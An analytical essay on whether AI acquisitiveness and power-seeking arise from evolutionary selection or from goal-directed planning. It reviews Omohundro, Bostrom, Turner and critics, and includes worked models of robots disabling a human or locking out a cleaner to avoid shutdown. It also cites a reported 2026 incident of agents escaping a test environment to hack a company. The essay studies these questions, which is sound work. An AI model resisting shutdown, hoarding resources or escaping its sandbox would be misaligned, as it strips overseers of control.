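# Selection and Planning as Sources of Acquisitiveness in Humans and AI Systems

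## Selection and planning as two sources of acquisitiveness

Acquisitiveness is a disposition to gather resources, control or influence beyond what the present task needs. A landowner shows it by continuing to buy fields he will never farm, and a computer program would show it by holding on to processing time after finishing its job. In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, Bertrand Russell (1950) used the word more narrowly, for the wish to possess as many goods as possible. He grouped it with rivalry, vanity and love of power as desires that no amount of success will satisfy. The definition used here also covers control and influence, and it applies whether or not the agent has anything like a wish.

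An agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, can become acquisitive through selection or planning. Its ancestors may have survived because they gathered resources, and passed the tendency on. Or the agent may have worked out that resources would help it reach its goal. The two mechanisms lead to different predictions about AI systems. If acquisitiveness is a legacy of the struggle to survive, a machine with no such struggle in its past should lack it, but if any competent planner arrives at it, that machine could become acquisitive too.

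### The two mechanisms

Selection is a process in which some variants persist or multiply more than others because of what they do. A variant's fitness is the expected rate at which it persists or leaves copies. In the standard case, the things that multiply are replicators, such as genes, whose copies share their features. According to *Replication* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in 1976 because entities other than genes might also replicate. He called the bodies that replicators build "vehicles", and how well these vehicles do affects how many copies the replicators leave.

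Selection can act within a single body as well as across generations of animals. The same entry describes certain immune cells that mutate at a very high rate. Cells that happen to recognise an invader multiply, and the fit between cell and target improves as the process continues. The adaptation is lost when the body dies. This selection is blind, meaning that no agent with foresight chooses which variants to copy. When people choose the variants, the process is called breeding or domestication.

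Planning is choosing actions by working out which of them would bring about a goal. A planner needs a model of what would follow from each action and a way to rank the results. A final goal is something the planner pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) suggests that an artificial mind could have final goals such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating decimals of pi. An instrumental subgoal is something the planner pursues only because it helps with a further goal. For example, a planner whose final goal is to calculate pi might want more computers, but it would have no reason to want them if they stopped helping with the calculation.

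An installed drive, by contrast, is a motive built in by past selection or learning, and it acts without the agent working out each time whether it is useful. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, a paper on how biologists talk about purpose, discusses an example from the biologist Ernst Mayr. A warbler on Mayr's porch in New Hampshire set off south one August night because its ancestors had done the same and had bred successfully. Mayr could explain the flight without attributing any goal to the bird, including reproduction.

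The literature on AI uses the word "drive" confusingly. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) applied it to any tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it, and he derived these tendencies from planning. Bostrom objected that the word suggests an urge. He observed that nobody speaks of a human drive to fill in tax returns, although most people have an instrumental reason to do it. In the terms above, Omohundro's drives are instrumental subgoals.

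Many AI systems get at least some of their behaviour from reinforcement learning, training that makes behaviour more likely when reward follows it. The system starts with a policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. When it tries an action, a scoring procedure returns a number, the reward, which might be a point for winning a game or for writing a program that passes its tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal settings so that actions that led to high reward become more probable and actions that led to low reward become less so. This cycle repeats many times. When the designers put the system to use, they can switch off the adjustment, and the policy keeps running without any reward. The training resembles selection because behaviour is kept or lost depending on its consequences, though it changes a single system rather than a population of copies. It could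 leave the system with a habit of picking things up, because doing so was rewarded in the past, or with an ability to plan.

### Two machines and their batteries

In an invented example, a hundred machines work at a remote pumping station where the mains supply sometimes fails. Fifty of them pick up every spare battery they pass, and fifty carry no spares. Each season, power cuts destroy half of the machines without spares and a tenth of the collectors. An automatic workshop then restores the number to a hundred by copying survivors at random, including their habits. After one season 45 collectors and 25 others survive, so collectors make up about 64 per cent of the survivors. Every further season multiplies the ratio of collectors to others by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After five seasons the ratio is, on average, about 19 to 1, and before long only collectors remain, although none of the machines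 has ever represented a power cut to itself or prepared for one.

A new machine works beside them, which engineers designed from scratch to keep one pump running, and it plans how to do so. The station's log shows no power cut longer than three days, a battery lasts a day, and fetching batteries takes time away from pumping, so the machine calculates that it needs three. It fetches three and replaces each as it wears out. In its first hour, an onlooker would see both it and one of the collectors picking up batteries that they are not using.

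Then the station gets a permanent power supply. The planner recalculates, gets zero, and stops fetching, but the collector keeps collecting because power cuts were never part of its motivation.

Real cases will seldom be so clear-cut. Endless gathering does not prove that an agent has an installed drive. The planner stopped at three batteries because gathering them took time. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it had to give up nothing that mattered to it to get resources, it could go on gathering them indefinitely to check yet again that there really were 32. A pump-minder that could gather batteries without losing time might likewise never reach a number that was quite safe enough. The collectors' habit also need not last forever. Under a permanent supply, spare batteries only add weight, and if the weight wears machines out, any variants that carry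 fewer will leave more copies. The line could lose the habit over many seasons, even if each collector kept it for life.

Russell described a similar human case. He took in two girls from Estonia who had barely survived a famine. Though they had plenty to eat in his house, they spent all their leisure stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. If this was an installed drive, it came from the girls' own hunger and did not require selection among their ancestors. But the story is weak evidence about mechanism. Russell only supposed that acquisitiveness comes from fear combined with the desire for necessities, and a child who has once starved might reasonably calculate that the plenty would end.

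### Where a motive comes from and how it works

"Why does it hoard?" can ask what process produced the disposition or how the disposition works inside the agent now. Answering one question does not answer the other, and biologists have long kept such questions apart. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) explains that Mayr separated proximate questions, about how a mechanism works, from evolutionary questions, about why organisms have it, and that in 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided each kind in two. For fever, a proximate explanation describes the mechanisms that detect its cues and adjust body temperature, and how those mechanisms develop in the individual. An evolutionary explanation describes the advantage fever gives and the evolutionary history of its mechanisms.

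The origin of a behaviour is also a poor guide to its present use because, as *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* notes, a behaviour may now serve a different function from the one it served when it first emerged. At the pumping station, collecting batteries lost its function on the day the permanent supply arrived, but the mechanism inside each collector did not change.

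Tinbergen held that his questions complement one another, and *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on explanations of human evolution, adds that many apparent disagreements disappear once people see that they are answering different questions. This is true of some of the disagreement about AI. "It never evolved" is an answer about origin. If true, it rules out a drive that natural selection installed, but the machine may still choose its actions by planning, and that could lead it to seek resources. The argument from planning describes what a planner would do, but doesn't show whether a given training process will produce one.

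Selection and planning are also compatible. Selection can produce planners, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave a reason why it might. Suppose that an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles and use up its resources, and rivals who notice the flaw can exploit it. Competition, in nature as in markets, therefore tends to remove irrational behaviour. Omohundro added that competition puts pressure only on the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting at the time, whereas a system that can examine its own design may look for all of them. This is an argument only for consistent behaviour, which could come from planning or from a good set of fixed habits. Selection will favour planning only where its benefits outweigh its disadvantages.

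Human acquisitiveness seems to come from both selection and planning. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, notes that evolution gave organisms more immediate goals rather than an explicit wish to spread their genes. In humans, these goals include food, safety, friendship and status, which tended to lead to reproduction in the environments where our ancestors lived. Someone may want a house on the best street in town because selection gave them a taste for status, and then plan and save for ten years to buy it.

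Planning can also lead an agent to give itself a new drive. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that expects a conflict, so it adds to its own values a desire for retribution even when retribution would harm it, and then reveals the change to its opponent as a deterrent. The agent has a good reason to adopt this desire, but afterwards it wants to retaliate whether or not doing so serves its other goals.

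### The dispute over AI systems

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that machines have no drive for power because they did not evolve. As *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, summarises the position, natural selection produced the human appetite for dominance, digital systems have no such history, and people who expect the appetite in machines are projecting their own nature onto them. Bostrom accepts a good part of this. He writes that an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, and it would be no great surprise if it cared about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

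Bostrom and Omohundro nevertheless expect acquisitive machines, because they think that planning alone is enough. The core of the argument, as Omohundro (2016) put it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, is that a system that aims to play good chess cannot play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. The same reasoning applies to resources, since space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. In his earlier talk, Omohundro said that he did not care whether engineers had built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means.

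Other writers argue that AI systems are also subject to selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development in a competitive economy meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection and will probably produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that the process looks more like domestication, in which people can select for docility, though they agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could pose a grave danger. They leave instrumental convergence aside in that paper, so a reader could consistently accept their reply to Hendrycks and still fear that planning would make an AI system acquisitive.

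Imitation is another possible source of acquisitiveness in AI systems, one that neither battery machine had. A language model learns from human writing, which contains a great deal of grasping and scheming.

In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler claimed that machines undergo selection. He made the claim in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and published in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter traced a line of descent from the lever to the machinery of the steamship Great Eastern, and from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the pocket watch. Butler wrote that usefulness to people has done among machines what natural selection has done among plants and animals.

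That is breeding, with people as the breeders, but Butler expected that machines would eventually rule the earth and keep people as people now keep horses and dogs. He thought the machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. He still advised destroying every machine without delay. He did not, however, expect the machines to be acquisitive. They would have "no avarice" and no ambition, and they would not need to gather anything because human attendants would bring them whatever they lacked.

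## The view that power drives come only from competition to survive

Butler thought that machines would come to rule the earth without avarice. Several present-day writers think that machines would not want to rule it, however intelligent they became. They argue that evolved creatures have lasting goals tied to their own survival because creatures without such goals left few descendants, whereas people program machines with goals limited to a particular task and period. They conclude that people who expect an intelligent machine to want power are projecting their own motives onto it.

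### From evolved creatures to machines

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he added that humans combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources only because natural selection, a competitive process, produced human reasoning. A designed mind could just as well resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, who ingeniously barbecue themselves for people to eat.

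Zador and LeCun drew the same distinction in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight for dominance but don't give it the urge to fight. They noted that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans live largely alone and do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun inferred that the pursuit of dominance is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

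The animal examples support the claim that intelligence alone does not produce a desire for dominance. They cannot show that competition to survive is the only source of that desire, because all of these species evolved by natural selection. Dominance is also narrower than acquisitiveness, since a solitary animal has no others to dominate but may still guard its food. The conclusion about machines assumes that competition is the only source of such behaviour, but planning might be another.

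In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that AI development lacks the competition to survive that usually produces power drives. He had been urging people since *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) to base their expectations on AI as engineers actually build it. In nature, whole organisms live or die, and one that fails to maintain itself passes nothing on, so every other ability came to depend on self-preservation. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), architectures (the model's layout), training procedures and data. Developers and their algorithms keep whatever performs well on the task, and no part of this process rewards a particular running system for lasting.

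Drexler concluded that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply intelligence when someone gives them a prompt or a role. Engineers can copy a system, update it and start it for a single job, so it doesn't need to reproduce, repair itself or persist. Many products now combine dozens of models that each run briefly, and it is hard to say which of these would be trying to survive.

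Boudry argued in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), drawing on Drexler, that the word "goal" covers two different concepts. In his account, evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and belong to a self with a deep impulse to preserve itself, while digital systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. He drew a similar distinction for deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings understands nothing, but the success of the trick affects how many copies of its genes are passed on. A deployed language model has no such stake in misleading anyone, so in his view it only appears to deceive.

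That establishes whose replication a behaviour serves, but a machine can mislead its supervisor regardless, and Boudry himself calls the appearance of deception worrying enough. His two concepts also fail to cover the planner at the pumping station, which has a narrow goal and no sense of self, yet pursues that goal for years and through every change of circumstance. Bostrom and Omohundro had this sort of machine in mind.

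### The chess engine and its plug

Boudry's best-known example is the chess engine, from his essay for Human Progress, also published as *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026). An engine picks the moves that give it the best chance of winning, and people naturally say it wants to win, but no engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. Boudry's explanation is that the engine's goal is confined to one game, or even one move.

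A chess engine's model of the world contains the board, the pieces and the legal moves, but not the plug, and no legal move would protect the plug. This could also explain why the engine doesn't resist being unplugged. An engine with the most persistent goal imaginable would behave in the same way, so the lack of resistance is little evidence of what kind of goal the engine has.

A hypothetical example separates selection from planning as explanations. Suppose a game-playing engine wins 90 per cent of the games it finishes, but a cleaner unplugs it during one game in ten. Engineers add the cleaner to its model and let it lock the door, which uses up thinking time and lowers its chance of winning a finished game to 88 per cent. If an interrupted game counts as not won, the engine's chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, with the door open and 0.88 with it locked. The engine therefore locks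 the door, although it has no history of competing to survive. If only finished games count, its chance is 0.90 with the door open and 0.88 with it locked, so it leaves the door open.

A goal can therefore leave a machine indifferent to interruption, as Boudry hopes, but this depends on how the designers score the interruption, and ordinary game-playing engines provide no test of that. He recommends goals of roughly the right form, in which the machine does a task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions, but the details are harder to get right. An engine whose average score counts only finished games would score higher if someone unplugged it whenever it was losing, so it would have a reason to arrange this if it could.

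Boudry also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the machine's reward to zero. This rule alone would do little to deter a machine that is rewarded only for finishing its job. Stopping halfway also earns it nothing, so resisting is the better option if there is even a small chance of doing so undetected. The designers would also have to reward the machine for stopping, or at least not count the stop as a failure.

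One reader of Human Progress described a missile as self-preserving until it isn't, and received the reply that a missile doesn't want to preserve itself. That seems right, but a system can act to protect itself without wanting anything, just as the engine can lock its door and keep the cleaner out.

### Tasks without a natural end

A machine that runs a pumping station or defends a computer network has a reason to secure its supplies for as long as the job lasts, which is much longer than it takes to fetch coffee. A deadline helps, but an agent like Bostrom's paperclip checker could still keep gathering resources to become more certain of success. Boudry acknowledges the logic that someone who wants to make absolutely sure of getting the coffee has a reason to stop anybody from interfering. A goal stays bounded only if it also limits how certain the machine should try to be and how much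 effort it should make.

Drexler accepts that more complex work will require lasting models of the world and skills that accumulate, but he argues that knowledge can persist without a lasting self. In what he calls fleet learning, many copies of a system share updates based on their pooled experience, so no single copy has to last. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will value its own survival. It works less well against acquisitiveness, because a project can outlast the machines working on it. A series of short-lived models, each passing on a plan to enlarge a data centre, could acquire as much as one long-lived machine.

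Readers of Boudry's essay objected that AI agents already pursue goals and can manage increasingly long tasks. They also cited the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Giving them a bounded task, a cybersecurity evaluation, did not limit the means they used. The case does not establish whether planning, a trained habit or imitation led them to act this way. Boudry remarks that these systems sit there impassively if nobody asks them anything, but the case makes this less reassuring, because people now ask them to do long jobs.

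### The 2019 exchange

LeCun shared the *Scientific American* article online, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell challenged it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the thread. Russell had already told *Vanity Fair* that a machine ordered to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and that any goal would therefore give it a reason to preserve itself.

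In the thread he turned the remark into a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. The only reward is for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human interferes with probability *p* and nothing else can go wrong, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* by leaving the human alone and with probability 1 by pressing the button. For any *p* above zero, the best policy is to press the button, even though the model includes no hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

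Zador objected that in reality pressing the button would be dangerous, because people might retaliate or might have built robots to protect themselves. In the model's terms, if pressing brings a probability *q* of failure, the robot should press only when *q* is smaller than *p*, and Zador thought it almost never would be. He added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. Stuart Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

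The model is a counterexample to the claim that a machine can have a motive for self-preservation only if evolution or a programmer put one there, but it cannot establish how often real tasks resemble it. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complained that nobody in the thread saw that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it, given the environment and the goals the system might have.

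LeCun gave five replies, and only the first concerns the motive itself. He said that once the coffee has arrived, the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. The other four were that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of an open-ended objective, that they could add new terms when something went wrong, that any machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a specialised defensive machine would beat a general one with similar computing power. These four are reasons to think that people could contain a dangerous motive. By then LeCun was defending a different position from the article's, which was that the motive would not arise because machines never evolved.

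He added that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would also seek dominance. But an animal that lives alone gains little by dominating others, so a pure planner in its place would not seek dominance either.

LeCun then mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Stuart Russell took this as proof that intelligent people do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw a routine correction of an ordinary mistake. Both descriptions fit, but the correction was presumably easy because the system, like the chess engine, had no model of the staff who might change its objective and no action that would stop them.

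Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, concluded that the dispute was ultimately about whether people can handle value misalignment, the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Stuart Russell was not. LeCun also pointed out that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous, because developers trained each system in advance and then ran it without using the objective. In such a system, however, the safeguards in the objective also stop operating when training ends, leaving only the behaviour they produced.

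In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that the worry about misalignment is self-refuting. His example is an AI that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. Such a machine would have to be brilliant and yet make elementary misunderstandings, he argues, since the ability to weigh conflicting goals is part of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his own premise that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that premise is right, a machine could fully understand that the townspeople do not want to drown and still have no goal that this knowledge affects.

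### What the defenders concede

Drexler revised his essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, he says explicitly that the arguments for instrumental convergence are correct given their conditions. He stresses the condition that a system must act on final goals and not merely reason about them. A chatbot, for example, can draft a plan to corner the copper market without carrying it out. When the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton restated the coffee argument to Quanta Magazine in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he limited it to agents that can create subgoals to achieve the goals people gave them. He and Drexler may nearly agree on that narrower claim.

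Drexler still maintains that the burden of proof is unequal. He writes that his opponents must show that dangerous agency emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, whereas he needs to show only that some designs stay steerable. That is fair against anyone who calls the danger inevitable, but someone who fears only that some developers will build acquisitive agents doesn't have to show that all capable AI becomes dangerous.

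Defenders of this view largely accept that machines that do evolve could develop power drives. In the 2025 version, Drexler allowed that some selective pressures might produce foundational drives. Boudry, who with Friederich regards current AI development as domestication, concedes that an unsupervised Darwinian tournament would be different, and reports that Pinker does too. Boudry's example is "Robotic Park", a fenced-off factory imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, where millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce. Boudry thinks it more likely that AI systems would go feral, escaping their breeders and replicating in the wild. He would ban the release of self-replicating agents, and he expects that people will need docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

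Boudry writes of drives emerging after millions of rounds of selection, which makes the danger sound remote, but he gives no calculation to support that number. Selection may well need that long to build a complicated disposition from nothing, but it works much faster on variants that already exist, as it did among the battery machines at the pumping station. Some such variants may already exist in AI systems, since Drexler points out that language models can reproduce the human pursuit of power when the context prompts it.

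## The view that any capable planner has reason to gather resources

Drexler and Boudry concede that machines might come to want power if they had to compete for survival. Omohundro (2008) argued that they might seek resources even without competition. He opened his paper with the example of a chess-playing robot, which he said will be dangerous unless it is designed very carefully. His argument assumes only that the robot has a goal and can plan for it, not that it has ancestors, rivals or emotions.

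### From chess to resources

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, describes a chess-playing robot with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The number rises with every game the robot wins. The robot takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. Winning takes computing time and electricity, and the robot would win more often with more of both. So if two actions differ only in that one also brings in extra computers, that action has the higher expected utility and the robot takes it.

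The same argument works for goals other than chess, such as computing the decimals of pi, provided that resources help achieve them. Omohundro derived other subgoals in the same way. A robot that could play more chess by copying itself should try to make copies, and one that would play less chess if its goal were changed should resist the change. His definition of a drive allows that other considerations can outweigh any of these subgoals.

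Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He used it to answer the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that winning at chess does not justify taking over a power station. Pinker made much the same point about intelligence and goals, although he found it reassuring. Bostrom defined a means as convergent if having it would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means, among which he listed survival, protection of one's goals, better thinking, better technology and resources.

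### How much a planner gathers

A reason to gather resources is not yet a reason to gather many. Suppose that a planner has one job, and that with *r* units of some resource it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. With no resources it fails. One unit gives it a 63 per cent chance, two units 86 per cent and three units 95 per cent, so each unit helps less than the one before. Each unit also costs the planner *c*, on a scale where success is worth 1. Its expected gain is therefore

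1 − e^(−r) − cr.

When the planner holds *r* units, gathering more raises its chance of success at a rate of e^(−r) per unit and carries a penalty of *c* per unit. The planner stops when the two are equal, at ln(1/c) units. It stops at about 3.0 units if the penalty is 0.05 and at about 4.6 if the penalty is 0.01, so dividing the penalty by five increases the stock by only about half. Even with a penalty of one millionth, it stops at about 13.8. The stock grows without limit only as the penalty approaches zero, as it does for Bostrom's paperclip checker. If the penalty is 1 or more, the planner gathers nothing.

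A planner with a longer horizon also gathers more. If the same stock will serve for a hundred such jobs, one after another, the planner stops gathering where 100e^(−r) = c. With c = 0.05, that is about 7.6 units instead of 3.0.

The goal can matter even more. Suppose a machine's goal is to compute as many decimals of pi as possible, and each extra computer adds the same number of decimals. If the first computer is worth buying, so is the millionth, unless computers become more expensive. By contrast, in *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. This agent has no reason to hoard anything, because hoarding would delay the milk.

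Planning therefore gives an agent a reason to acquire things, but the strength of that reason depends on the drawbacks of acquiring them, the horizon and the goal. People who fear advanced AI often expect the drawbacks to shrink as machines become more capable. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that a superintelligent machine faces few drawbacks already assumes something about its desires. This doesn't seem right for time and effort, which matter for almost any goal and which greater skill reduces. It does seem right for harm to other people, which adds to *c*, the loss per unit, only if the planner gives it weight. A planner that loses 0.01 per unit in effort will stop at 4.6 units, or at 2.3 if it also counts 0.09 per unit for the harm it does.

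### What "most reward functions" means

The calculation above starts from a known goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what one can predict about an agent whose goal is unknown. They used Markov decision processes, the kind of model Stuart Russell used for his coffee robot, with a reward function that assigns a number to each state the agent can be in.

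A small decision tree shows the idea. A robot stands at a junction. One path leads to an "off" state, which it can never leave. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the robot can enter any of them and stay there. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The robot switches itself off only if "off" has the highest reward, which happens in 6 of these assignments. In the other 18, it walks into the hallway.

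This is what Turner and colleagues meant by "most reward functions". For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the branch with more options as favour the other. The theorem applies when the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one. Here, if we relabel "off" as "room A", everything the robot could get by switching itself off it could also get from the hallway. The agent must also have no other way of reaching the states in either branch. The result holds however steeply the agent discounts future rewards.

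The paper defines the power of a state *s* as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ, a number below 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. V* is the total discounted reward the agent collects from *s* if it acts as well as possible, R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2. The hallway has a power of 3/4, because that is the average of the largest of three such numbers.

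Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that they also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but their theorem does not establish this. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to capturing acquisitiveness, because its agent allocates resources among regions and can use them to produce more. But Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that their result depends on particular rules for how each region changes and what it yields.

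### What the count leaves out

Developers train a machine towards particular goals rather than shuffling numbers. If they train the robot at the junction to switch itself off on request, they are aiming at the 6 assignments out of 24 that favour "off", and the count doesn't show how often they will succeed. Thorstad stresses that the model contains no learning and no training environment. As an example, he rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most shuffles favour some crime, but that does not make him any more likely to commit one.

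The comparison is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it is less reassuring about machines, because Thorstad's upbringing worked and nobody yet knows how reliably training works. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this line of work in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Any such result has to assume something about which goals training leaves possible, and how plausible its conclusion is depends largely on that assumption.

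Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the states. He replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If the robot at the junction has ten of these to choose from, ten of the thirteen end states are in Dreamland, so in 77 per cent of the shuffles the robot goes there and never leaves. If this tendency is real, engineers have an easy remedy for machines that resist shutdown. But if it isn't real, because a sensible agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, then the number of states in a diagram is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

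Thorstad's dilemma is a serious problem for arguments that count reward functions, but it does little to weaken Omohundro's original derivation. A robot whose goal is to win at chess wins no games in any of the ten dream states, so it has the same reason to avoid all of them as it had to avoid a single "off" state.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

In his definition, Bostrom infers that an agent will probably pursue something from the fact that it would help the agent. Gallow and Thorstad both reject this inference. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

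Both men have a high *c* in the stopping-point calculation, because of lost time in Gallow's example and scruples in Thorstad's. A defender of convergence can accept both examples, because Omohundro claimed only that an agent will seek resources unless something counteracts the tendency. But then the argument alone can't predict what a particular machine will do. That also requires knowing the machine's *c*, which depends partly on what it values.

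Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether a system with a goal must be the relevant kind of planner. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It reliably produces a tidy house but does not look for new ways to do so. A thermostat is even simpler, but one could improve it step by step until it upgraded the house, bought research and built a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees. Grace argues that a system can stop anywhere along this range and still be useful. If full maximisers are as destructive as people fear, customers have a reason to prefer something less thorough, just as many employers would rather hire people who follow the rules.

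Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing something more like the rule-following machine. The AI agents now used for long tasks are somewhat less like that. Her distinction still limits the argument, which applies to a system only to the extent that it searches for effective means and acts on what it finds.

### Agents with random goals

As a concession to Bostrom, Gallow then supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random. Each way the world might turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia. The numbers are independent of one another, and all have the same expected value. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one act is to seize a power station and the other is to leave it alone.

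The tie is less damaging than it looks, because agents gather resources to use in later choices, and a one-off decision has none. Gallow does find biases in decisions with several stages. In one example, Sia can take the prize on offer today, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are five prizes and Sia must take the last if it has refused the others. The first prize will be Sia's favourite only one time in five, so four times in five it waits. An agent with randomly chosen desires is thus more likely to make choices that allow more choices later.

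Gallow also finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and that in many decisions it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no bias towards resources as such and calls the convergence thesis "mostly false". That verdict seems too harsh, because money, energy and computing time commonly open up later choices, and he allows that gaining resources and gaining choices can overlap in particular decisions.

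Gallow supports his distinction between options and survival with an unusual game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which carries a one-in-six risk of death and, if Sia survives, leads to the same choice again. Because pulling the trigger can lead to more choices, a Sia with random desires will probably do it. This result depends on the rule that Sia has nothing more to decide after taking the safe option, whereas an agent usually has more choices if it survives than if it dies. But the game does show that a bias towards options becomes a bias towards survival or wealth only in some circumstances.

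Tarsney tries to say what those circumstances are. A lottery, in his framework, is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, and an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that we know nothing about the agent's goals, except that it is not indifferent between all outcomes, and proves two main results:

- If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more besides, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. The larger set is never worse, whatever the agent wants, and for some goals it is better.
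- If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Extra money or computing power might have this effect if it raised the agent's chances at whatever it tried.

Gallow objects that if power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful, since birthday candles are also useful if having them requires no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his results also have consequences for choices that do involve a sacrifice, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will run some risk to reach it.

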